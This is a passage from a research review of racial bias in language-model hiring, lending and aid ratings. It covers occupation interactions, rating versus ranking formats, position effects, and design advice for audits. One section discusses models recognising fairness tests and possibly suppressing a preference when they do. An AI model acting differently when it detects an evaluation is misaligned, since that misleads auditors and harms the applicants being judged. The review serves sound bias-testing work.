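| HR | Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| HR | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.28 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Teaching | GPT-4o | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Teaching | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
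| Teaching | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Teaching | Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Teaching | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Finance | GPT-4o | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Finance | GPT-4o-mini | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Finance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Finance | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
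| Finance | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.58 | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.45 |

Excluding Llama, 42 of the 48 gaps are 0.08 points or smaller. In HR and teaching, a gap of 0.08 points is equivalent to changing four of 50 scores by one point each.

In HR, the only gap that stands out among these four models is GPT-4o's −0.18 for Black names. It deserves a follow-up, but it is the largest of 48 gaps, and some of them would be fairly large by chance. With experience text, GPT-4o rated Black HR applicants 0.06 points above White ones, and its gap for Black names averages zero over the ten occupations.

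In teaching, 13 of the 16 gaps for models other than Llama favour the minority group, the same direction as in Gaebler and colleagues' test on teaching applicants in Texas. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model's four gaps all use the same White average. If ten White-named résumés happen to score a little low, all four minority groups appear to be ahead.

In finance, the two OpenAI models mostly rated minority applicants slightly higher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated three of the four groups lower, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed almost no difference. These results give no reason to think there is a racial gap specific to finance, though about nine résumés are too few to rule out a small one. Llama 3.3 70B showed a large gap, but that result isn't conclusive until someone repeats the test. Repeating it would be easy, because Wen and colleagues have published their code and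 data and anyone can download the model. A repeat could send every version of the résumés in random order within a single run and check whether those with Asian, Black and Native American names still score half a point lower.

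## Do other studies find that the gap depends on the occupation?

There is little evidence that racial gaps in model ratings rise or fall with the racial make-up of an occupation, though few studies have tested this directly. The largest test, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), covers 177 occupations. The models slightly favoured Black candidates, and this advantage was not reliably larger or smaller in jobs that employ more Black workers. Models associate jobs with races, sometimes very strongly, when they describe a typical worker, but that is a different task from rating an applicant.

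### What dependence on occupation means

A significant gap in finance and a nonsignificant one in HR don't show that the gap depends on the job. The test has to be on the difference between the two gaps, which statisticians call an interaction between race and occupation:

*interaction = racial gap in finance − racial gap in HR*

Suppose the gap is −0.20 points in finance and −0.10 in HR, each with a standard error of 0.08. The finance gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is significant, and the HR gap isn't. But the difference between them is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Two significant gaps in opposite directions would be better evidence that the gap depends on the occupation, because if the estimates are independent, the difference between them must be significant too.

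Detecting a difference between two jobs' racial gaps takes four times as much data as detecting an overall gap of the same size, because the standard error is twice as large when the data is divided equally between the jobs. Gao and colleagues, who tested 14 models on 6,006 job postings, publish only one racial gap per model across all jobs. They could split it by job title, but if they divided their 24,024 pairs into ten equal groups of jobs, a comparison of any two groups for GPT-5.4-mini would have 80% power only for a difference of at least about 2.2 percentage points. That is larger than the overall gap for 13 of the 14 models.

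Testing every job separately also produces false alarms. With ten jobs, four minority groups and five models, the layout of *FAIRE*, there are

*10 × 4 × 5 = 200 comparisons, and 200 × 0.05 = 10 expected false positives*

About five of the ten false alarms would favour White applicants and the other five a minority group. Each job has 20 comparisons, so if they were independent, roughly six of the ten jobs would appear to have a racial gap for some group and some model, even if no model responded to race. Comparisons that share the same White average aren't independent, so the false alarms would tend to cluster, and a cluster in one job looks even more like a real effect.

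### A direct test on 177 occupations

Wang and colleagues avoided this by estimating the interaction across all the jobs at once. They used official US data on the skills, education and experience that each occupation requires to generate 100 candidates per job, and GPT-4o turned these into résumés. A short block on each résumé stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status. Each model chose between two résumés with different qualifications, and a regression separated the effect of race from that of qualifications. Twenty of the 29 models had been through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. These included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which now have successors. Each model made 400 choices per occupation, or about 1.4 million across the 20.

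These 20 models chose Black candidates about 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. In a choice between two equally qualified candidates, one Black and one White, that means picking the Black candidate about 52% of the time. The regression also estimated how this advantage changes with three characteristics of the occupation:

| Change in the occupation | Change in the odds of choosing a Black candidate | 95% interval |
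|---|---|---|
| Wage one standard deviation higher | +1.5% | 0.0% to +2.9% |
| Total employment one standard deviation higher | +0.2% | −1.0% to +1.4% |
| From the smallest to the largest Black share of workers | +3.4% | −2.0% to +9.1% |

The estimate for workforce share is positive, which suggests that models favour Black candidates more in occupations where more of the workers are Black. The estimated advantage rises from 6.5% in the occupation with the smallest Black share to 10.1% in the one with the largest, but the data are also compatible with no change or with an advantage that more than doubles. An equivalence test would therefore not rule out an interaction as large as the average effect.

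The wage estimate for race narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051). Wang and colleagues found a clearer result for gender, where the advantage for women grew by about 2.3% for each standard deviation of wage (p < 0.001). These results don't show that wage matters for gender and not for race, because the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its own standard error. The comparison between finance and HR has the same problem.

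A regression on three characteristics can also miss an occupation that is unusual for some other reason, such as contact with customers. Finding such cases would require testing whether the 177 gaps vary more than sampling noise would explain. The experiment stated each person's race and asked for a choice between two people, so it doesn't show how a name would change a rating from 1 to 5.

Other 2026 work on newer models provides little evidence about occupations. In Chupilkin's test, all 18 models scored Black applicants above White ones, by an average of 1.14 points out of 100, but the only job tested was operations manager. The test also included two tasks besides hiring, and the Black advantage was 0.94 points for loans and 1.62 for renting a flat, with overlapping intervals.

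A model's gender preferences can follow occupational stereotypes. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-associated ones. Most of these models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, whereas Wang and colleagues found that women's advantage grew with pay. So even for gender, where the effect of occupation is easier to detect, its direction seems to depend on the models and the test.

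### Older ratings of ten occupations

Three studies from 2024 each covered several occupations and compared their results with the workforce. The models they tested are now several generations old. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a rating test. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score résumés from 1 to 100 for ten occupations, including HR specialist, secondary school teacher and financial analyst. They used 32 names, eight for each of four racial groups, and repeated every request 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked the model for an overall rating, how likely it would be to interview the candidate, and how likely it would be to hire them, which produced 48,000 scores in total.

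Armstrong and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 gave people of colour lower scores than White people in more White-dominated fields. They base this on a chart that splits the occupations at 77% White, the average for the US workforce. HR, where exactly 77.0% of workers are White, falls in the whiter group. The paper's regressions have no race-by-occupation term, so they don't test whether the gap differs between occupations.

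The regressions include a measure of racial representation, which appears to be the share of workers in the job who belong to the applicant's own group. If so, this is a narrower test of whether the gap depends on the occupation, and the result contradicts the chart. With the overall rating prompt, each additional percentage point of own-group share lowered the score by 0.014 points, whereas a model that followed occupational stereotypes would have raised it. In the regression's predictions, Black names score about 0.2 points higher than White names for chief executive, where 6% of workers are Black, and about 0.6 points lower for nursing assistant, where 36% are. With the interview and hiring prompts, the coefficients were +0.007 and −0.001, and neither was significant.

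This also changes the meaning of the paper's main racial result, that GPT-3.5 rated Black names 0.91 points below White ones. Because the regression includes this measure, 0.91 is the predicted gap for a job that employs equal shares of Black and White workers, which none of the ten jobs does. At the jobs' actual workforce shares, the average gap is roughly −0.1 points.

The significance of the −0.014 is doubtful in any case, because each occupation had only one résumé. A difference between nursing assistants and chief executives may come from the two résumés rather than the occupations, however many times the model scored them.

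### Salaries for 28 occupations

Recommending a salary is more like rating a person than choosing a name is, because the model returns a number for one candidate at a time. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) took 20 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed signs of gender, and inserted each of 320 first names. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B then recommended a salary. The study used over 750,000 prompts in total, including those for a hiring test and a smaller test without biographies.

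Nghiem and colleagues report that the largest differences between groups are about 5%. Their table for individual jobs includes a few larger ones. The largest is for rappers, where GPT-3.5's figure was 8.0% higher for Hispanic women than for White men. The gaps were under 2% for most jobs. The table makes 392 comparisons, covering seven groups compared with White men across 28 jobs and two models. More than half are statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20.

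For Black men, the direction was mostly the same in every job. GPT-3.5 offered them significantly more than White men in 16 occupations and less in one, and Llama 3 offered them more in 16 and less in two. Here are the gaps for a few jobs, as percentages of the salary offered to White men:

| Job | GPT-3.5, Black men | Llama 3, Black men | Llama 3, Black women | Llama 3, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
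| Accountant | +0.6 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −4.4 |
| Teacher | +0.4 | +1.9 | −0.8 | not significant |
| Nurse | not significant | not significant | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| Surgeon | not significant | −1.8 | −4.8 | −3.7 |

Llama 3's offers to Black men are significantly higher for accountants and significantly lower for surgeons. This is the strongest evidence that the gap depends on the occupation in any of the studies that had models put a number on a candidate with a full background. But these two jobs were picked out of 28 after the results were known. The analysis also accounts for differences between biographies but not between names, although the same 40 names represented each group throughout. If a few of those names happen to get unusual offers, the gaps will look more certain than they are.

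White men are a poor reference group for Black women because the comparison mixes race with gender. In the table, Llama 3 offered Black women accountants 1.5% more than White men, but almost 6 points more than White women. It offered Black women surgeons 4.8% less than White men, but only about 1 point less than White women, so most of that gap is associated with gender.

These salary gaps don't consistently track the Black share of workers in an occupation. Nghiem and colleagues list that share for 18 of the 28 occupations. If nonsignificant gaps are counted as zero, the correlation between that share and the gap for Black men is about +0.3 for Llama 3 and −0.5 for GPT-3.5.

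### Matching résumés to job descriptions

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to find the résumés most similar to a job description. The model doesn't write a score or an assessment of the applicant.

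They put names on 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, using three embedding models. For each occupation and model, they took the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether Black and White names were equally common among them. White names were significantly more common in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. (The paper gives the number of tests as 27, but 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number, so the percentages may include other cut-offs besides 10%.)

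The few results that favored Black names don't track the Black share of each occupation's workforce. Black names were favored only for secondary school teachers (6.1% Black) and a category of miscellaneous managers (9.2% Black), and only with one of the three models. In HR, which has the largest Black share of the nine occupations at 14.7%, White names were still favored or there was no significant difference. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that these models have a general preference for White names rather than a set of occupational stereotypes. This is reasonable, but with nine occupations and a separate test for each, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship with workforce shares.

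The general preference for White names depended far more on the choice of names than on the choice of occupation. The White names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as common as the Black ones, Black names were significantly ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

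### A typical worker is not an applicant

Racial differences between occupations are clearest when a model is given little more than the job and a name. Nghiem and colleagues ran a hiring test in which they gave the models four first names, one from each racial group, and asked which candidate was most suitable for a job. They told the models that all four had similar education and experience, but provided no résumés. GPT-3.5 chose a Black man's name 52.5% of the time for a rapper and 9.0% of the time for an accountant. With 200 choices for each job, that difference is more than ten standard errors. For translators, it chose an Asian man's name 72% of the time.

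Among men's names, GPT-3.5 chose White ones most often in 30 of the 38 occupations where its choices were significantly uneven, and Llama 3 did so in 18 of 36. But the choices also partly followed the racial makeup of the workforce. Across the 30 occupations with official figures, the correlation between the Black share of workers and how often GPT-3.5 chose Black names is about 0.56, averaging over men and women. It falls to 0.42 without social work, which has the largest Black share and was among the jobs for which the model most often chose Black names.

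When GPT-3.5 chose names for accountants, it picked a Black man's name only 9.0% of the time, when equal treatment would give 25%. Yet when it recommended salaries for accountants, it offered Black men 0.6% more than White men with the same biography. In the name test, the model has to choose one name and has no other information about the candidates, so an assumption about who usually does the job can decide the answer. In the salary test, it also has a biography to use, and each candidate gets a separate request, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

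*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines workers that models invent rather than applicants that they rate. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium wrote more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. The prompt named only the job and the country, and the model chose the person's race. The study compares the profiles with US labour statistics and separates two kinds of error. A model can make a group too common or too rare across all jobs, or it can exaggerate the differences between jobs, for example by making an occupation that is half Hispanic almost entirely Hispanic.

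Nghiem and colleagues found that, averaged over the models and jobs, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Nearly all the models' housekeepers were Hispanic, compared with about 52% of real housekeepers in the 2023 figures the study used.

These errors matter for anyone who uses invented people in research or product design, but they aren't racial gaps in ratings, which are judged by a different standard. Tests of invented people compare the model's output with the workforce. If 6% of chief executives are Black, a model that invents Black chief executives 6% of the time is accurate. Rating tests compare two scores that should be equal, so a model that scores a Black applicant lower because of that 6% figure is wrongly penalising the applicant for the makeup of the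 workforce.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about physical attractiveness, but it also reports racial biases in a significant portion of its scenarios. Seven small open models saw photographs of 462 people's faces and chose between two descriptions of each person, in 91 scenarios that included stereotyped jobs. As with the invented profiles, the models had to guess what someone was like, with no qualifications to assess. A forced choice between two jobs also can't show a gap in either job on its own, because anything that makes one answer more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount.

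A stereotype in one task could carry over to another, so these studies are a good reason to test ratings in the same occupations. But the available comparisons suggest that the carry-over is weak. When Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 320 résumés from names alone, it gave none of the Black names a job in engineering, but its ratings of Black and White names on identical résumés differed very little on average. DeepSeek V3.1 was one of the four models that together underrepresented Black workers, but when Gao and colleagues gave it matched profiles, it accepted Black-named applicants about one percentage point more often than White-named ones.

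## Does the result depend on how the question is asked?

It can, but the clearest reported example is less certain than it first appeared. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid. The models slightly favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. Their data rule out a ranking penalty of that size for Black job applicants, but not for Asian applicants, the only group for which Lukk had clear evidence of a reversal.

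### Ratings and rankings of the same people

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, and put each one under names that signal White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave single appeals a priority from 1 to 5 and also ranked sets of two to five appeals. These are the gaps between each group and White claimants, with 95% intervals. A negative number means the group did worse:

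| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

These effects are small. Losing 0.067 positions on average amounts to dropping one place in about one of every fifteen rankings. Only Asian claimants had a reliable advantage in one format and a reliable penalty in the other.

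Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier studies disagreed about the direction of bias. Format can only be part of the explanation, because Gaebler et al. and Armstrong et al. both asked for ratings of one applicant at a time and reported racial gaps in opposite directions.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran took their base profiles from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark with 12 nameless profiles for each of the three fields, and used the same 40 full names as Lukk. The five models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

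The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the 0.090 points that Lukk found. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names in shortlisting was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to +0.2).

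A small rating advantage for Black names still seems more likely than none in lending and hiring. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074), about three standard errors from zero, which would be clear evidence if it were the only comparison. In hiring, four of the five models rated Black names higher. However, all the models saw the same names and the same few profiles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In triage, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

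Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test of the reversal, which was whether the gap for Black applicants in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (−0.15 to +0.17). But Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, only an advantage in ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran's results for Black applicants follow the same pattern at about half the size, so they don't contradict Lukk's. Asian applicants would have been a better test. Their difference between formats in hiring was −0.02 standard deviations (−0.29 to +0.24). A ranking penalty of the size Lukk reported would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, so this interval is far too wide to confirm or rule one out.

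### What the null results rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their analysis could detect a gap by adding artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, and both intervals excluded zero. It estimated added gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but those intervals included zero. The analysis can therefore detect large gaps, but it can't reliably detect one as small as Lukk's. The check also tests only the statistics, not whether the models connected the names with a race.

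The equivalence tests, which use Lukk's published effects as limits, are stronger evidence. The hiring ratings narrowly passed, and the lending and triage ratings are also precise enough to rule out an advantage of 0.090 points.

For rankings, the limit was 0.067 positions, and the first hiring results were too imprecise to show whether the gap was within it. The researchers disclose that, after seeing this, they collected four times as many rankings again and added them to the originals. In the combined data, the gap between Black and White names was 0.008 positions, and the whole 90% interval was within 0.052 positions of zero, so this test passed too. However, the test was for Black applicants, and its limit came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty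 of 0.067 remains possible there.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. The models ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower than White claimants and rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither can be distinguished from zero. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal is specific to charitable aid.

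The two studies also built their rankings differently. Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that forcing models to choose may explain part of the reversal. Forced choice is unlikely to be the main reason. They recalculated Lukk's Asian penalty and found it was larger when the appeals differed from one another (0.075 positions) than when they were identical except for the name (0.050). In their own study, the models never gave tied ranks to differing applications, even though they could.

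A more plausible reason is that Vohra and Ravikiran ranked applicants of four different quality levels. A name can hardly change the order when one applicant is much stronger than the next. Lukk designed the appeals to be roughly interchangeable, so the name could matter more.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A set of four identical résumés under four names is easy to recognise as a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran measured this by showing each model its own earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. They asked once with multiple-choice answers, one of which was a fairness test, and once with an open question. They also included sets in which all the names signalled the same race and gender, so there was no bias of either kind to find:

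| What the model saw | Sets with all four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One profile, names of one race, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Four profiles, names of four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Four profiles, names of one race | 0% | 74% | 5% |
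| A single application | – | 50% | 0% |

One explanation for the ties is that the models identify a fairness test and suppress a preference they would otherwise show. Another is that identical applications deserve equal ranks, which the instruction allowed. The ties are not specific to race, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models identified every set with identical qualifications as a fairness test, including the hobby sets, and hardly any other set when the question was open. Separating them would require identical applications that a model doesn't identify as a test, or differing applications that it does.

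The hobby sets also weaken an argument in Lukk's study, which had models divide $10,000 among claimants. The typical model split the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, but only 2% of the time when they also described different situations. Lukk suggests that models recognise the obvious comparison, and points out that they rarely split the money equally between appeals that differed only in why the person needed help. But the cause of someone's need, unlike a hobby, is a reason to give them more or less.

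The average gap between White and other claimants was $36 in the obvious sets and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. These figures average the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random variation tends to make them larger. Since the amounts varied much more in the disguised sets, part of the increase may be noise. Sets with names of only one race would show how much of the gap arises by chance.

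How often models recognise a fairness test depends heavily on how researchers ask. Given multiple-choice options, models labelled 74% of the sets of four same-race profiles as fairness tests, although those sets contained no racial comparison. The open question is probably more informative, and when asked it, no model described an application shown alone as a fairness test. Most rating studies send one application at a time, so models may recognise those tests much less often than side-by-side comparisons. However, a model's description of a request's purpose may leave out some of what affected its answer.

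### The order of the candidates

Models that compare several people can favour whoever comes first. To separate this from race, Vohra and Ravikiran used a balanced arrangement called a Graeco-Latin square. Here is an example, with applicants numbered from 1 for the strongest profile to 4 for the weakest:

| Request | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
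| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each race appears once in every position and once with every profile, so any advantage from being listed first helps all four groups equally. This design also keeps any single request from looking like a test of bias.

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so the study shows that order matters about as much as the names, but not that it matters more. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would give the same people this advantage every time.

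The effect can be far larger in other models. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on general questions about stereotypes, including Laya, the small model that picks from fixed answers. Swapping the first two answer options changed between 0% and 73% of choices, depending on the model, and between 22% and 33% of Laya's choices. They recommend that researchers run every such question in both orders, which doubles the number of requests.

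The labels on the candidates can also affect the result. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to pick the best match from a list of résumés did well when the best match came first. The first résumé was always labeled "A", and when the researchers shuffled the labels, they found that much of the model's success came from a tendency to pick "A".

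### Wording and context

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning seems to matter little. Vohra and Ravikiran tested two paraphrases, and neither changed the racial gap by more than 0.02 points. Asking for more deliberation did not consistently widen the gaps either. *AgentFairBench* compares a direct request for a score from 0 to 100 with requests to reason step by step, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to ask for more information if needed. In hiring, 4 of the 14 combinations of model and instruction showed reliable differences between groups, two with the direct request and two with the imagined debate. White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group.

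The information a prompt gives about the applicant can matter much more. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write emails telling applicants the result of their application. This is a different team from the one that tested 361,000 résumés. The prompt didn't say whether to accept or reject the applicant, so the models had to choose. The researchers combined 41 job settings, five phrasings and four descriptions of the applicant's qualifications with 300 first names, and collected more than two million emails. The models date from 2023, so the results don't describe current models.

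Overall acceptance rates differed by only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points between the most and least favoured of six groups. But this average hides large changes with the applicant's stated qualifications. The table shows the acceptance rate for Black names minus the rate for White names of the same gender, in percentage points:

| Stated qualification | Mistral 7B, women | Mistral 7B, men | Llama 2 13B, women | Llama 2 13B, men |
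|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | +0.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Highly qualified | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Somewhat qualified | +8.3 | −4.2 | −4.1 | −3.0 |
| Not qualified | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Llama 2 favoured Black names when the prompt didn't mention qualifications and White names when it called the applicant "somewhat qualified". Mistral accepted nearly all the highly qualified applicants and almost none of the unqualified ones, so the name could matter only for borderline applicants. A study that described every applicant as highly qualified would have found almost no racial gap in Mistral, and one that used only borderline applicants would have found large gaps in opposite directions for women and men.

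The job advertisement in the prompt can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment with 20 pairs of advertisements and six small models. One version of each advertisement welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used exclusionary phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The prompt gave the candidate's race but no other background, and the model returned a score from 1 to 10.

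With the inclusive text, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White ones 7.16, a racial gap of +1.29 points. With the exclusionary text, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, a gap of +0.09. The paper describes this as a penalty for candidates who aren't White, because their scores fell further. On average, though, the exclusionary text removed nearly all of Black candidates' advantage, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates all still scored slightly higher than White ones. The exception was Mistral, which scored candidates who weren't White 1.27 points below White ones with the exclusionary text.

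These scores measure how strongly the model would recommend the job to the candidate, not how good the candidate is. A recruiter might reasonably hesitate to send a Black candidate to a firm whose advertisement suggests that they wouldn't be welcome. The model also had no qualifications to assess and almost nothing to go on except race and the advertisement. In the earlier test with 361,000 résumés, which included work histories, an equal-opportunity statement made no difference. The advertisement experiment is a good reason to use the employer's real advertisement in a test, but it is weak evidence about ratings of full applications.

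### What a sound test would include

A sound test would use the employer's planned format, instruction and advertisement, because a result in one format may not hold in another. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, covering gender, age and social class but not race. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance. Forced choices between equal job candidates mostly favoured women, while freely written text followed male stereotypes. An employer therefore shouldn't choose a model based on its rank in one fairness test.

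The profiles should include many borderline applicants. In *AgentFairBench*, the main model advanced 99.3% of the strong hiring profiles, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the weak ones, so a name could rarely change the decision for a strong or weak profile. If the test compares candidates side by side, each racial group should appear equally often in every position and with every profile. Some of these sets should contain names from only one group, to show how much the results vary without any racial difference.

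Before collecting data, the researcher should also choose the main comparison and the smallest gap that matters. They should then test whether the analysis can detect an artificial gap of that size, and separately check that the model infers the intended race from the names. In *AgentFairBench*'s check, four models and ten people identified the intended race of every name. Vohra and Ravikiran ran no such check, so a failure to infer race from some names could explain part of their null result.

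The number of profiles needed depends on the size of that gap. *AgentFairBench* recommends at least 36 profiles, with three ratings of each version, to detect a shift in one group's scores equal to half the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores. If that standard deviation is about 4 points out of 100, the detectable shift is about 2 points. Detecting a 1-point shift would take about four times as many profiles. At the price the paper reports for Claude Haiku 4.5, rating 36 profiles three times under names from six groups would cost only about $1.30.

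## Why do the gaps arise, and what reduces them?

A racial gap could arise because models learn stereotypes from text, because post-training corrects those stereotypes too little or too much, or because a racial cue carries other information, such as social class. There is evidence for all three causes, but none alone explains why models favour Black applicants in many hiring tests and penalise Black borrowers in a mortgage test. Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy but one of the least reliable. Hiding race from the model, or editing how the model represents race internally, has worked better, but researchers have tested both mainly on yes-or-no decisions and rarely on numerical ratings.

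### Associations in the training text

A model learns which words tend to occur together, so it learns to associate names with the circumstances of the people who have them. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how this affects advice. They put 40 names into 42 prompts, which asked, for example, how much to offer for a used bicycle or what starting salary to offer a lawyer, and sent each combination 100 times. GPT-4, now several generations old, suggested offering much less for a bicycle or car when the seller had a Black-sounding name. Its answers also disadvantaged Black people in most other scenarios, but it favoured Black names when predicting how well a basketball player would do in the draft. That exception suggests the gaps come from stereotypes about particular activities rather than a general preference for White names.

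Such associations can persist in models whose answers look fair. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) revealed them with word-association tasks in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. However, a word association does not necessarily change how a model rates a full résumé.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for associations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. They wrote one set of sentences for experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another for novices, and recorded the average activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the expertise score measures how far the activations for a new prompt point in that direction:

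*expertise score = activations · (expert average − novice average) / length of the difference*

Fuentes and Mueller tested three small open models on 2,000 work-related questions, each followed by a line stating a detail such as the user's race. Gemma-2-2B had lower expertise scores for Hispanic and Asian users than for White and Black users, while Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race. But reading level is a crude measure. An answer could be less thorough or more condescending at the same reading level, so a better test might reveal some of the hidden difference.

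The expertise score can affect decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise, the share of IT applicants it would hire rose from 49.6% to 74.6%. When they pushed the other way, it fell to 24.8%. But their evidence of hidden racial bias doesn't extend to hiring. They report in the main text that internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task, but their detailed results in the appendix show no significant racial difference in either hiring rates or expertise scores. The task used names instead of labels to signal race and included only 111 résumés, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

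### What post-training changes

Fuentes and Mueller compared models before and after post-training and found that the ranking of groups by expertise score mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the associations came from the earlier training on text. One exception was Gemma-2-9B, which gave White users lower scores after post-training. Wang and colleagues, who also tested models without post-training, conclude that alignment amplifies the role of race in hiring decisions.

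Overcorrection would explain why most recent models favour Black names in hiring, but other tests show the opposite gap in models of about the same age. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications, each with a stated race and one of three credit scores. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often, and interest rates 0.35 points higher, for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical applications. Eight leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns. Yet in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that GPT-4o, released in the same year as the GPT-4 Turbo version in the mortgage test, favoured Black job applicants.

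Developers may have corrected models more strongly for hiring than for lending, perhaps because hiring is a familiar example of discrimination. Neither study tests this, but a correction that worked equally on every task could not produce both results.

Karvonen and Marks tested one explanation for the preference for Black candidates. Their prompts included a description of company culture from Meta's careers page, with phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. They suspected that this language made the models favor Black candidates, but when they deleted it, the preference remained about the same size.

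### Features bundled with the cue

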